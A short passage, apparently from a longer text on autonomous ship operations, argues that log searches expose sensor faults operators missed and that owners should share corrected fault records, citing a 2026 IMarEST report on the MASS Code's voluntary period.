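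Such searches also correct a bias in the owner's statistics. If operators reported five sensor faults in a year, the owner may believe they catch nearly everything. If the search finds the same five and seven more, the operators missed seven of 12. Some of the seven may have been harmless, but the search still gives better evidence than a count of reports. Operators will honestly record when they noticed a fault only if the owner does not punish them for noticing late.

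One owner may see a particular failure once in ten years, so sharing the results would help. In *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, published in October 2026 by IMarEST, a professional body for marine engineers and scientists, Liam Talbot argues that the Code's voluntary period is a chance to gather operational experience before the mandatory version, and suggests that the institute could help the industry capture the lessons. For training, the most useful thing to share would be the corrected row, along with the software version, what the screen showed and how long the operator took to notice.
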